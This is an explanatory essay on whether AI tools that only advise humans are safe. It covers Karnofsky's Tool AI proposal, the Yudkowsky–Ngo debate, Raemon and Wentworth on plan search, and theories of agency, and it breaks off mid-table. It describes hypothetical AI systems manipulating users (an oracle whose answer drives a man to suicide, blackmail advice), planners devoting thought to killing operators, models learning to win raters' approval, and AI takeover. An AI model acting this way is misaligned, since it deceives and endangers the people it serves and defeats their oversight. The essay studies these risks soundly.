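# Where the agency lies when a human and an AI assistant solve hard problems together

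## What is the proposal that humans plan and AI only advises?

Tool AI is a proposed way of using very capable artificial intelligence. The system predicts the results of possible actions and shows them to people, who then decide what to do and do it themselves. *Tool AI*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, credits the term to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The proposal appeals to people who fear advanced AI because they mostly fear a machine that pursues a goal through its own actions in the world, and a machine that only provides information takes no such actions. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that argues against the idea, fairly summarizes its promise: humans approve and execute every action, and they get equally good results "without the risk".

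Karnofsky (2012) made the proposal in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a LessWrong post of 11 May explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute hoped to make sure that any machine far more intelligent than humans would be "Friendly", meaning that whatever it tried to maximise would be something humans could live with. Karnofsky doubted that this could work. He wrote that even if the institute built its machine, had a formal argument for the machine's safety, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the argument, he would still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%. He admitted that he had no tight argument for that figure. He based it on a general suspicion of complex plans that nobody can try out in part, watch and correct, and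 he saw switching on an all-powerful maximiser as such a plan because it allows only one try.

Karnofsky's alternative, modeled on Google Maps, lets people correct the software again. Google Maps computes several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver can take that route, change the settings to get another, send it to a friend or ignore it. The software does no better when the driver follows its route, so Karnofsky saw no reason for it to deceive anyone. He thought that nearly all software worked this way, or that programmers could easily make it do so. Watson, IBM's question-answering system, spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have listed its top candidates with a score for each.

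Karnofsky reduced the contrast between a tool and an agent to two instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would most increase some chosen quantity, given the available data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a reader, describing the action, its likely effects along the way, and other actions that would also score well. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can replace the execution with a display. Karnofsky suspected that the two can always be separated in an intelligent system, because it has to consider and score actions before it performs one, though he said he was not highly confident of that.

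In this report, an agent is a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. A tool, or non-agentic assistant, is an AI that returns answers or plans and leaves a person to choose and act. An oracle is an AI that only outputs answers to questions, however it works internally.

Karnofsky wanted to distinguish tools from oracles. The writers on oracles he had read seemed to him to picture either a hostile agent locked in a box or an agent carefully designed to want to answer helpfully. In both cases, the machine has a goal that its answers might serve. In his tool, a separate routine displays the results after the calculation finishes, and nothing evaluates the display by what the reader does next. Such a program might misread a question and rank a bad option first, but it would have no goal that misleading the reader could serve. A year earlier, he had used the terms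 more loosely and described the same design as a form of oracle, which it is by the definition just given.

### The program, line by line

The most exact statement of the idea is a few lines of pseudocode, a sketch of a program meant for human readers. Karnofsky emailed it on 18 May 2011 to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and a supporter of the Singularity Institute, and the two later published their correspondence as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). They called the imagined system "Google Maps AGI", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. With simpler names for the parts, it looks like this:

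```
grade = make_grading_rule(request)
for each action on the list:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    value = grade(outcome)
    if value beats best_value:
        best_value = value
        best_action = action
report(best_action)
```

The first line of the code turns the user's request into a rule for grading outcomes. If someone asks for the quickest drive to the airport, the rule gives early arrival a high score. For this step, Karnofsky required only an ordinary person's ability to understand what a speaker wants. The program makes a new rule for each request, which helps reconcile the code with his later claim that a tool has no overarching quantity of its own to maximise.

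Next comes the loop. It takes the actions on a fixed list one at a time. For each, the prediction function works out what would follow if someone performed the action, using a fixed body of data larger than any human could process. The grading rule turns that outcome into a number, and the program keeps the action only if the number beats the best so far. Write A for the list of actions, D for the data, f for the prediction function and U for the grading rule. When the loop ends, the program holds

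a* = the action a in A for which U(f(a, D)) is largest.

The final line shows the action a* to the user. Karnofsky pictured an interface that breaks the action into its parts and displays predictions for different times and under different assumptions. If a programmer replaces the final line with an instruction to execute a*, the program becomes an agent, even though every line above it stays the same.

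Plan search means looking through possible courses of action for one whose predicted outcome scores well. In this program, the search finishes before the user sees anything. If the list holds a million actions, the machine predicts the outcome of each and the user reads one report. She can reject the chosen action, or change her request and run the search again. Those are real powers, but she exercises them on what the search returns. The code keeps no record of the other high-scoring actions, although the 2012 description adds a summary of them. A working system also wouldn't check every option, as Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute noted in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), so the plan it produces depends on both how it searches and what the user asked for.

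Five days before this email, Karnofsky had sent Tallinn a shorter, two-line program that computes a prediction for one hypothetical action and prints it. The program doesn't loop or grade anything, so somebody has to think of the action first. "Humans plan and AI advises" describes this program well but the longer one badly, because in the longer one the machine finds the plan, and the human only makes the request, judges the plan and carries it out. By 15 May Karnofsky was already describing a system that takes a goal and returns instructions for reaching it.

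### What the proposal leaves open

The goal he gave as an example in that email was to become powerful. Karnofsky told Tallinn that even the two-line program would be "enormously dangerous" if it predicted well enough, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world than about anyone connecting it to a machine with a mad goal of its own. He expected it to be safe with a well-meaning user who let other people check his power. So the proposal addresses the danger of a machine acting on a goal that nobody intended, but not the danger of a user with bad intentions.

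One of Tallinn's two worries was the prediction function, which he called a rug with all the potential problems swept under it. Karnofsky himself said it was the only part that had to do something the humans and computers of the day could not. He argued that prediction is just calculation, since people estimate what an action would lead to without performing it, and a computer can do the same. That is true of a formula applied to a fixed set of data. It is less clear how far it is true of a predictor good enough to out-think its users, because nobody in the exchange could describe how one would work.

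Tallinn also thought a tool could too easily be turned into an agent. He argued that anyone could write a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the predictor for what data to send over the internet to strip the atmosphere of oxygen, and then sends it. Karnofsky granted that this was probably easy, but he relied on people's caution, since in his experience they connect software to the world only once they are very confident in it.

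The 2012 essay answers two related objections, in a passage reproduced in full in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a LessWrong repost of the section on tools. Some of Karnofsky's critics held that a machine would reach general intelligence by rewriting its own code, and that this would inevitably make it an agent. He answered that developers could run a tool through a set number of rounds of improvement and get a better tool at the end. Others held that teams would build agents anyway to outrun their rivals. He replied that a programmer that reckless would not apply a theory of Friendliness either, and that the remedy was security against such people. This reply works against the Singularity Institute but does little to support the tool proposal, because a tool protects nobody from a team that chooses not to use one.

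Google Maps is also a favorable example for this proposal. The roads are already on the map, so the possible actions are known in advance. A driver often knows the town well enough to notice when a route heads the wrong way, and if she doesn't notice, she loses twenty minutes. Research problems tend to lack all three advantages.

### A battery researcher and her assistant

Suppose a researcher's lithium-ion cells wear out after 500 charges because the electrolyte, the liquid that carries ions between the battery's electrodes, slowly breaks down in use. She wants 1,000 charges, so she asks an AI assistant how to double the electrolyte's lifetime. The numbers are invented, but the task is ordinary.

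Suppose the assistant supplies only facts. She asks which reactions consume the solvent, which additives leave a protective film on the electrode, and what a trace of water does to the dissolved salt. The answers may be better than any colleague's, and a lopsided selection of facts might even bias her towards one approach. But she thinks up the candidate recipes and decides which ones to spend a month testing in the laboratory, so the plan search takes place in her head and her notebook.

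Now suppose she asks for a plan, and the assistant returns five in ranked order. It selected them from perhaps 10,000 combinations of salt, solvent, additive and charging schedule, each with a predicted lifetime. She takes the top plan, mixes the liquid and starts the test. This is Karnofsky's program with a person in place of the instruction to execute. The result also depends a good deal on the grading rule. Charging a cell to a lower voltage usually makes it last longer but store less energy. If the rule counts only charges, the top plan may reach 1,000 by lowering the voltage. She will probably catch this, because the voltage appears in the plan and she knows what it does, but she might miss a less familiar trade-off.

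In the last version the assistant runs the experiments. It controls a robot that mixes electrolytes and a rack that charges and drains the test cells, and it picks the next mixture from the results. She has set the goal and may be able to shut it down, but no one approves a mixture before the robot makes it. By the definition above this assistant is an agent. The laboratory robot is a genie in the finer classification that Tallinn borrowed from a book the philosopher Nick Bostrom was then writing, in which oracles answer questions, genies fulfil wishes, and sovereigns have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world.

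An assistant can move from ranking plans to running experiments in small steps. Good predictions need data, and collecting data is a kind of action. Karnofsky answered, in the reposted section, that a tool treats its data as fixed and, when more would help, suggests what to collect and why. He would allow it a few simple actions known in advance to be safe. He also thought developers could drop particular steps of human review, one domain at a time, once those steps had proved reliable. In the battery laboratory, the assistant might suggest measuring the water content of each batch. After fifty sensible suggestions, the researcher lets it take that measurement without being asked, then order the salt, then choose the next mixture. Each permission looks reasonable by itself, but together they let the assistant do what the robot does.

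Many AI assistants of 2026 have moved beyond only giving advice. They also write and run code, operate other programs and send messages. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It that argues AI is dangerous, attributes this change to commercial demand, because users want assistants that act. Giving advice alone is now one of several ways an assistant can be used, and the same product may offer it alongside the others.

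People still do serious work with AI as an adviser, and the hard case is when the AI gives them a ranked plan. The researcher asks, the assistant ranks the options, and she reads the ranking and acts. The researcher, the assistant and this procedure form a combined system that can be examined as a unit. Karnofsky and Tallinn had already discussed such teams. Karnofsky expected that in any given field, a human working with a computer would surpass human ability before a computer did so alone. If he was right, powerful planning appears first in the combined system, and it matters whether the human is steering, meaning that her choices change the outcome in a direction she intends.

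When a person carries out the plan, is the danger of a powerful plan search gone, or does it now lie in the person and the AI together? Would judging the five plans differently have led to a different electrolyte, closer to what she wanted, or would she have approved whichever plan was ranked first? And if the whole plan is too much for her to judge, how far can she divide it into pieces she can judge before her approval of each piece is no longer evidence of whether the whole plan is good?

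## Does passing a plan through a human make it safe?

If the battery researcher mixes the top recipe on her assistant's list, she gets the same liquid that a robot would have made from it. The relocation argument starts from that fact and concludes that a human who carries out an assistant's plans moves dangerous planning into the combined system without removing it. It goes like this:

1. Some goals are so hard that only a strong plan search finds a plan that reaches them.
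2. A plan that works has the same effects whoever carries it out.
3. A strong search can return plans that score well and also do serious harm, and the people who read them often can't see the harm.
4. People who follow such plans will therefore do much the same harm as a machine that carried them out itself.

Yudkowsky and others who share his worry developed this argument piece by piece between 2012 and 2022, mostly in reply to people who doubted parts of it. Karnofsky put his hope in the human who reads the plan. If she can see the harm in it, she can reject it and the argument fails, so the argument depends heavily on what a reader can check.

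### Checking an answer without following the reasoning

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky objected that the last line of Karnofsky's program, the report to the user, is harder than it looks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, might report that you will lose unless you move a pawn, but the actual reason is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. Similarly, an oracle might output a DNA sequence for a protein that it predicts will cure cancer. To confirm this by reasoning, a person would have to work out how the protein folds, which Yudkowsky said humans couldn't do on their own. After a dozen answers like these, the user is taking the oracle's output on faith.

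But people can often check an answer without following the reasoning behind it. Yudkowsky's reply gives the example of the Rubik's Cube. By his account, researchers took some thirty years to write a program that solves any position in at most 20 moves. Yet a child can check one of its solutions by making the moves. A laboratory can make the protein and test it, which is slow but doesn't require anyone to understand the oracle. The battery researcher can't review 10,000 predictions, but she can charge and drain a cell. Unreadable reasoning is a much bigger problem when the trial is dangerous, or when the harm shows up in something the trial doesn't measure.

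Yudkowsky thought that requiring plans people can understand would create a new problem, because a program that picks its explanations for their effect on the reader is also planning how the reader will react. He borrowed an example from a commenter. A man asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program answers that he will certainly die of it soon, and that its report is 99.999% reliable. He kills himself, so the disease is gone, the cost is zero, and the prediction has come true. A program that scored explanations only by their accuracy would rate this one highly, while one that scored them only by the result might tell him something false that led him to do what it rated as good.

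Karnofsky meant his separate display routine to avoid this. In the comments he described a procedure based on AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. He supposed that programmers had a workable approximation of AIXI. Their program would compute the best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about it, such as how it would affect some named thing. The programmers would study the output, adjust the goal and rerun the program until the policy looked safe, and only then implement it by other means. Karnofsky thought this would work better than any attempt to prove a machine safe before running it, because people could learn from experiments.

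Yudkowsky answered that no simple routine could translate AIXI's policy, because AIXI predicts the world with a huge mixture of programs and nobody knows what the parts of those programs stand for. He added that people who ask about a plan's effects mean the effects they care about. Two plans might both rescue your grandmother from a burning house, but one might also destroy her music collection. A program that doesn't know people value music may not mention the loss. If it instead lists every change, including changes to its own files, the list will be too long for anyone to read in full.

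Karnofsky replied that the calculations inside Google Maps are unreadable too, yet its route display works fine. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest for software that recommends films. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to find out why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky suspected that its makers had good tools for finding out, and said he might check.

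I find the music collection more telling than the argument over Netflix.

A plan that passes through a human can still be unsafe, even if the program answers every question truthfully. A battery researcher can ask about lifetime, voltage and cost, get three correct answers, and never learn that the new solvent gives off a toxic gas when a cell overheats.

Yudkowsky did not claim that human approval is worthless. He treated acting without approval and acting without a human in between as separate risks for a specialist to weigh. He had tried to work out what people gain, and how much, when a person approves an AI's suggestion, but admitted that he hadn't got far in stating this precisely.

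### Retyping the output

He returned to the question in September 2021, in a written conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful than he was. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute moderated, and the transcript appeared online as Ngo and Yudkowsky. In it, Yudkowsky asks readers not to present any one of his points as his main argument, because he chooses which points to raise based on what each person doubts.

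Ngo asked about a system that makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down for humans to look at. Yudkowsky asked how the system would select the plans. He then described a superintelligent machine that designs nanomachines, which are built from individual molecules. The machine could send DNA sequences straight to a laboratory that makes proteins, or a person could read the sequences off a screen and retype them into an email to the same laboratory. Yudkowsky saw no obvious difference in safety between the two.

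The typist in this example only passes the sequence along, which a cable could do. She could refuse to type, but she doesn't know what the DNA would make, so she has no grounds for refusing one sequence and typing another. Her role would matter a great deal if she could recognise a dangerous sequence, or test it in a sealed room first. So the example shows that passing a plan through a human adds no safety by itself, but it doesn't settle how much safety a person competent to judge the plan would add.

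Yudkowsky also said that the danger lies in the work people want done, whatever does it. He calls this work "consequentialism", meaning a search for actions that lead to a chosen result, not the ethical theory of the same name. To show that the danger doesn't require a scheming mind, he imagines a malfunctioning time machine whose outputs lead to more paperclips. If killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, the machine's outputs will reflect that fact without any malice. Calling the machine an adviser would not make its outputs safer to follow.

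In his notes on the conversation, Soares restated the point using the example of a start-up plan that will make you rich virtually every time, whatever your rivals do. To work that reliably, the plan has to include ways of noticing obstacles and getting around them, perhaps by analysing your competitors' psychology and exploiting their weak points. This is true whether or not an agent wrote the plan. You also can't infer what a plan's target is from how good the plan is at reaching it. In Soares's sense, a human and an AI who keep revising their plan together as events unfold are still carrying out a plan that holds to a target, provided that it works.

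### A planner for imaginary situations

Ngo next suggested a planner for hypothetical situations. It takes a description of a situation and a goal, and returns a plan that would reach the goal. Ngo thought a system that reasons about how to reach goals was really different from one that chooses what to say in order to reach its own.

Yudkowsky granted that such a planner was a coherent idea and might be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He doubted that training would produce it, since a system trained on hypothetical problems need not end up caring only about hypothetical problems. A plan that would kill its operators in an imagined situation might also kill them in the real one. If somebody describes the real world to the planner and calls it hypothetical, the same unchanged machine will return a powerful plan for the real world. Soares said that many readers would still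 object that the planner only describes plans and doesn't execute them. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a difference but said a single added command could remove it.

Anyone who wants advice will describe the actual world. The battery researcher needs a plan for real cells, so she loses the protection that comes from keeping the planner on imaginary problems. Ngo's distinction still applies, however. A planner with no goal of its own, like Karnofsky's tool, has no reason to mislead her, so she has to check its plan for mistakes and omissions but not for deception.

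### Ninety-nine per cent on the problem

Ngo then asked about systems that fall between these two cases. Some of a planner's thinking goes into solving the problem, and some might go into manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. He accepted that these are not fundamentally different kinds of thinking, but suggested that people might train a system to spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulation. One way might be to let it output only a short outline of each plan, which leaves less room for harmful details.

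Yudkowsky replied that a system that designs nanomachines and spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal. He said the share would have to be so small that the system never finishes the thought. This is a fair objection to the 1% figure, since 1% of a very long computation is still a lot of computation. It is a weaker objection to the general idea of tilting, because it implies that a small enough share would be safe.

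He also doubted that a shorter plan is safer. He could write a perfectly safe program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" But if a short outline could save the world, and people could follow it, he wanted to know why nobody had already thought of it. He thought the machine must have understood many complicated things to find it, and that the danger comes from that effort, however short the outline is.

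Ngo later summarised Yudkowsky as saying that no training method could produce the 99% system. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying he meant that the methods people find first won't produce it. He expected people to have only three months to two years after the first such machines appear before somebody else destroys the world with one. He thought that people could build almost anything safely if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. Nearly all his claims about what planners will be like are about what happens by default.

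Ngo proposed estimating the split by comparing how much extra reward a system gets in training from starting to model humans with how much it gets from becoming better at engineering. A model trained only to predict how long battery cells last would get almost no extra reward from modelling humans. An assistant trained on people's ratings of its advice can earn extra reward by modelling the raters, and it may learn to shape plans to win their approval. Yudkowsky answered that skills can develop without being directly rewarded. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for chipping stone handaxes and outwitting each other, and the abilities they gained that way later let humans build nuclear power plants, which evolution had never rewarded.

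### The exception for mathematics

Early in the conversation, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view ruled out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky's view allowed for such an AI. If humanity could be saved by a machine-readable proof of one theorem a little beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory, he would see a plausible, though not certain, way to survive. Developers could build a system that memorises a vast number of fairly shallow proof patterns and searches through them deeply. He thought it might well be much easier to build a superhuman theorem prover that wasn't an agent than to build other superhuman systems safely.

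Ngo correctly guessed one reason why Yudkowsky considered science more dangerous than formal proof, which was that humans have to understand and judge a scientific result, while a computer can check a proof. Yudkowsky added that scientists form hypotheses about the real world, so an AI doing science has to model it. Scientists also design experiments, which is already a search for actions with useful consequences. An AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would fall somewhere in between.

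A proof checker does the reviewing that Karnofsky gave to the user, and it hardly ever makes a mistake. In fields with a similar checker, people can accept answers from a machine they don't understand or trust.

Yudkowsky's complaint about the theorem prover was that he knew of no theorem that would save the world. He wanted a "pivotal act", drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example was a swarm of nanomachines that melts the specialised chips that AI runs on. Most researchers want something far more modest. An assistant too weak for a pivotal act may still double the life of a battery, and his complaint gives no reason to think this assistant is dangerous.

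### Counting the plans that would work

A few months after the transcript appeared, the LessWrong writer Raemon retold a conversation with the AI researcher John Wentworth in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022). Wentworth asks Raemon to picture a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the plans near the top involve gaining money and power, because these help with almost any goal. Most ways of gaining power are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan can violate them in many ways. The list contains these harmful plans even though nobody in this picture chooses or does anything, so an oracle that takes its answers from the list will pass the harm on.

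Raemon then imagines a researcher who promises to inspect the plans and reject the unfriendly ones. She may not be able to tell which ones are unfriendly, and even if she can, she may have to read an enormous number before she reaches a good one. Wentworth suspects that people picture an oracle producing 100 plans, about half of them reasonable, when the true proportion is far lower.

Several commenters disputed the counting. One pointed out that "most plans" means nothing without a way to weigh them. A finite list leaves out plans above a certain complexity, and an infinite list needs a weighting, which will tend to favour simple plans. Another argued that the proportion depends on what the AI can output. If it can output only a chemical mixture for doctors to inject, some conceivable mixture contains tiny robots that seize power and then research a cure, but an absurd number of parts would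 have to fit together. A bad mixture is much more likely to kill both the cancer and the patient. If the AI outputs a computer program to run on a server, the program has to gain a lot of influence before it can treat anyone, and gaining a bit more is a small step.

By this reasoning, the electrolyte recipes are fairly safe. Bad ones may ruin cells or start a fire, but a list of salts and solvents leaves little room for an AI takeover. A plan to get the new battery into every car in Europe would leave much more room for that. The second commenter expected people to want AI for broader requests like this because they are so profitable.

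Soares raised a different worry about oracles. In a large and unpredictable situation, nobody can write the whole plan down beforehand, because it would need a branch for everything that might happen. The oracle might find no plan, or run out of time and memory. It might instead return a plan to run some other reasoning system as events unfold, or ask for fresh observations and return one step at a time, with no explanation that a human could follow. In either of these two cases, people have to make sure that the reasoning system or the constantly consulted oracle is safe, so they gain little from having asked only for a plan.

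Other commenters tested this on chess by asking whether an oracle could write a book that would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion. One of them looked for an opening in which Carlsen's replies were easy to predict. Over six moves, the chances of the expected reply were 73%, 72%, 83%, 100%, 55% and 85%, which multiply to about 20%. Within six moves, Carlsen would usually play something the book hadn't predicted, leaving the beginner without guidance. She would do much better by asking a chess program for every move, but then the program would be making all the decisions.

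Soares allowed that some problems don't need plans with so many branches. For example, a huge amount of fast trial and error might cure cancer. Another commenter noted that arguments of this kind assume the goal stays the same throughout the task. Someone who starts looking for a new job often wants a different sort of job by the time she finds one. This partly answers Soares's claim about teams. If the researcher changes her mind about what she wants as the results come in, and the assistant adjusts its next plans to match, they aren't pursuing one fixed goal.

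### From chess to the galaxy

Ngo also replied to Raemon's dialogue by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks. His list was, in order, beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis (an open problem in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the United States, solving the alignment problem (making AI do what people want), and taking over the galaxy.

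The argument has the same structure for every task, but it plainly fails for chess, where programs beat grandmasters without hurting anyone. Ngo thought it very likely failed for the poem too, and probably for the Riemann hypothesis, though he was willing to accept it for the galaxy. What makes curing cancer more like the galaxy case than like chess?

One commenter answered that danger depends on how hard a task is and how much it involves the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, while building a billion-dollar company is hard and requires dealing with customers, rivals and governments. Ngo thought this made sense but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Another commenter said nobody knows the exact threshold.

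Others argued that even chess isn't safe. A sufficiently powerful machine whose only goal was to beat the grandmaster might drug him. An oracle asked for the surest plan might advise the player to mention the grandmaster's recent trip to Madrid, hinting that someone knows about his affair. Ngo replied that everyone already agreed an arbitrarily powerful AI is dangerous, and that he wanted to know what some AI that people can build could do safely. Chess programs are harmless largely because they can output only chess moves, which supports the commenter who thought the form of the output matters so much.

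Ngo's positive case rests on comparative advantage, meaning what a system does well relative to its other abilities. Humans took over the world without solving the Riemann hypothesis. Their intelligence is general, but evolution shaped it more for building civilisations than for mathematics. AI might be the reverse, very good at science and comparatively bad at taking over the world. Ngo accepted that a capable enough system could do both, but he cared about whether the first systems able to do some really valuable piece of science would also be dangerous.

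Yudkowsky and Ngo were both speculating about machines that did not yet exist. Yudkowsky expected the two abilities to arrive close together. He compared separating them to building a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. This is possible in principle, but training a system to drive red cars well will also produce one that can drive blue cars. Ngo cited GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could do a range of reasoning tasks while showing little sign of pursuing goals. Yudkowsky attributed this to many memorised shallow patterns and did not expect such systems to become truly general without something more.

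Ngo also remarked in 2021 that people can fill the gaps in a less general AI and so achieve much more with it. A researcher who supplies long-term memory, persistence and a sense of what is worth doing can use an assistant that lacks all three. Working through a human then lets people reach a hard goal with a weaker and safer machine, a benefit the relocation argument leaves out.

### What a careful reviewer achieves

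A reviewer who catches most bad plans can still approve more bad plans than acceptable ones if bad plans are much more common. Suppose an assistant proposes 10,000 plans, of which 1% are acceptable, and the reviewer approves 90% of the acceptable plans and 5% of the bad ones. She approves 90 of the 100 acceptable plans and 495 of the 9,900 bad ones, so about 85% of the plans she approves are bad.

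Now suppose that 90% of the proposals are acceptable and the reviewer is exactly as good as before. She approves 8,100 acceptable plans and 50 bad ones, so about 0.6% of her approvals are bad. In general, if g is the share of acceptable proposals, a the chance that she passes an acceptable plan and b the chance that she passes a bad one, then

share of approved plans that are bad = (1 − g)b / (ga + (1 − g)b).

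A second reviewer helps a lot if her mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's, but much less if the same plans fool both. The table uses the same error rates, except that in the third row the second reviewer passes half of the bad plans that got past the first.

| Acceptable proposals | Reviewers | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | Share of approvals that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
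| 1% | One | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| 1% | Two, with unrelated mistakes | 81 | about 25 | 23% |
| 1% | Two, with similar mistakes | 81 | about 248 | 75% |
| 90% | One | 8,100 | 50 | 0.6% |

Commenters on Raemon's dialogue argued over the same point with far larger numbers. One imagined a reviewer who wrongly approves one in a million harmful plans. If there are 100 harmful plans for every good one, she approves 10,000 good plans for each harmful one, but if there are 10^50, she approves 10^44 harmful plans for each good one. A second commenter answered that people can keep adding checks, and the first replied that the checks won't be independent.

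The second commenter also thought that the rarity of good plans was less of an obstacle than it sounds. Once people can tell good plans from bad, they can train the search on their judgements so that it proposes good ones more often. Someone objected that if each plan takes ten hours to judge and only one in 100 million is good, reviewers will work for about 100,000 years before they approve anything. But reviewers can help train the search before it finds a good plan, by saying which of two bad plans is better or which part of a plan is at fault. Researchers had already used comparisons like these to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The objector agreed that comparisons would help but doubted that they would always be enough, since it is very hard to build a self-driving car that never crashes even though people can easily tell when one has.

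So the result depends heavily on what the assistant tends to propose, and training can change that. The reviewer's approval rate gives her some indication of which case she is in. She approves about 6% of what she reads when 1% of proposals are acceptable, and about 82% when 90% are. If she rejects nearly everything, she should worry about the few plans she lets through. But a high approval rate is less reassuring than it looks, because an assistant that has learned to produce convincing bad plans will also get one.

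The size of the harm matters as well. If the researcher carries out 100 approved plans, each with a 0.6% chance of being bad, the chance that at least one is bad is about 46%. In a battery laboratory, a bad plan means a wasted month or a burnt bench. If one bad plan could kill everyone, a 0.6% chance per plan is far too high.

### Which assumptions are in dispute

Nobody in these exchanges denied that a working plan has the same effects whoever carries it out. They disagreed about how strong a search a useful task requires. Yudkowsky's claim that people need a powerful and general planner is persuasive for the tasks he had in mind, such as designing nanomachines to stop every rival AI project. It is much weaker for designing a better electrolyte, and neither he nor Ngo could say at what point between these two tasks the danger begins.

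The argument also depends on harmful plans being common among the assistant's proposals. Wentworth's list gives some reason to expect this for open-ended requests, but it concerns all the plans that exist, and the reviewer sees only the ones the assistant selects. Almost every possible sequence of chess moves loses to a grandmaster, yet a good chess program reliably proposes winning ones. Yudkowsky and Wentworth most doubted that an assistant could be as reliable about everything else people value, when nobody can write those values down as rules.

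Finally, the reader has to fail to notice the harm. She often will if she must judge a plan by its explanation alone, as with the DNA sequences. She is more likely to notice it if she can try the plan cheaply on a small scale and measure what might go wrong. The battery researcher can do that with a single cell in a fireproof box, but nobody can do it with a plan that can only be carried out once, on the whole world.

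## Which part of a human–AI team is the agent?

According to the relocation argument, the battery researcher and her assistant form a single system that plans. But only she cares about batteries, so one could reasonably call her the agent and the assistant her equipment. Which view is right depends on what makes something an agent, and the people who have tried to define agency disagree.

The agent seems easy to identify in two of the three versions of the battery example. The researcher does the planning when the assistant only supplies facts, and the assistant does it when it runs the robot. The version with the ranked list is harder, because the assistant predicts the outcomes and the researcher acts.

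### Whose preferences direct the thinking

*Cyborgism* (2023), an essay by Kees and the pseudonymous janus, locates agency in preferences. It describes thinking as a series of many small mental steps, most of which follow from habit or association. In an agent, lasting preferences also steer the thinking at critical points. Each nudge has little effect by itself, but many nudges in the same direction add up.

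Kees and janus thought that a language model trained only to continue text, which they called a simulator, has no preferences about where the text ends up. It extends a passage by following the patterns in its training data, and never makes a less accurate prediction to reach a particular ending. A person can therefore supply the preferences while the model does much, perhaps most, of the thinking. They called this arrangement a cyborg. The human is in control of it because she is "the only one steering".

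Their main example is Loom, an interface that janus built for GPT-3. The model writes several continuations of a passage, and Loom keeps them all as branches of a tree. The user reads them, picks one to extend, prunes those that have gone wrong, and can return to any earlier point to start a new branch. Janus usually chose at least once per paragraph, from a handful of continuations or sometimes over 100. The largest tree ran to about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch to about 300. Janus typed little more than half-sentences and single words, but claimed to be able to steer the text anywhere.

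One episode makes it less obvious who was steering. Before Loom existed, janus was using a cruder tool to explore a story where a character mentioned a "Loom Space". Janus branched the story and had another character ask about it, and the model produced an operating manual for a "Loom of Time", with principles for its users. Janus had been selecting for some kind of revelation but hadn't expected a manual, and said the system gave back far more than janus put in. Janus's preferences directed the search, but only in outline. This is one enthusiast's account of their own practice, and it includes no comparison with someone picking branches at random.

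When the battery researcher asks only for facts, her preferences direct nearly every step. When she asks for a ranked list, her preferences shape the request, and the program then compares thousands of recipes without further input from her. Her preferences still direct the search indirectly if the grading rule captures what she wants, but if the rule omits how much energy the cell stores, her preferences about storage don't affect the search. A battery planner built like Loom would stop every few steps to show her the branches. *Cyborgism* doesn't explain how to tell a critical point from a minor one, so it doesn't settle how often the planner would have to stop.

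Kees and janus also warned against training models further on human ratings, because this gradually makes them more goal-directed. The user then relies on a system whose preferences she can't inspect. Commercial assistants are commonly trained this way, so even one that only supplies facts may have some influence of its own over which facts the researcher sees.

Kees and janus acknowledged two weaknesses. First, nobody had turned their intuitions about agency into a formal test, so people might build a team in which the human is not the source of agency and fail to notice. Second, usefulness and agency tend to increase together. Improving a missile's shape or the way people aim it can make it more accurate, but nobody can predict every gust of wind. A computer that corrects the missile's course in flight makes it far more accurate, but also makes the machine slightly goal-seeking. Letting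 the assistant in the battery laboratory adjust each recipe after a test has the same effect. Kees and janus doubted that requiring human approval would change this. They wrote that if a machine does the work an agent would do, its builder has probably found a new way to build an agent.

### A mouse, some ice and a piece of cheese

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a formal test for agents. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

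Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can aim left or right, but ice sometimes makes it slip the other way. The cheese is in one of the two outer squares. The causal graph has three variables, and each arrow means that one affects the next:

```
direction chosen → square reached → cheese or no cheese
```

The mouse goes where it aims with probability p, and the cheese is on the right with probability q. If it aims right, it can find the cheese by going right when the cheese is there, or by slipping left when the cheese is there instead. Its chance of success is

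pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Kenton and colleagues start with p at 75% and q at 90%, then ask what happens if the cheese moves. The table also covers the case where the ice is more slippery.

| Mouse goes where it aims | Cheese is on the right | Success aiming right | Success aiming left | Better aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
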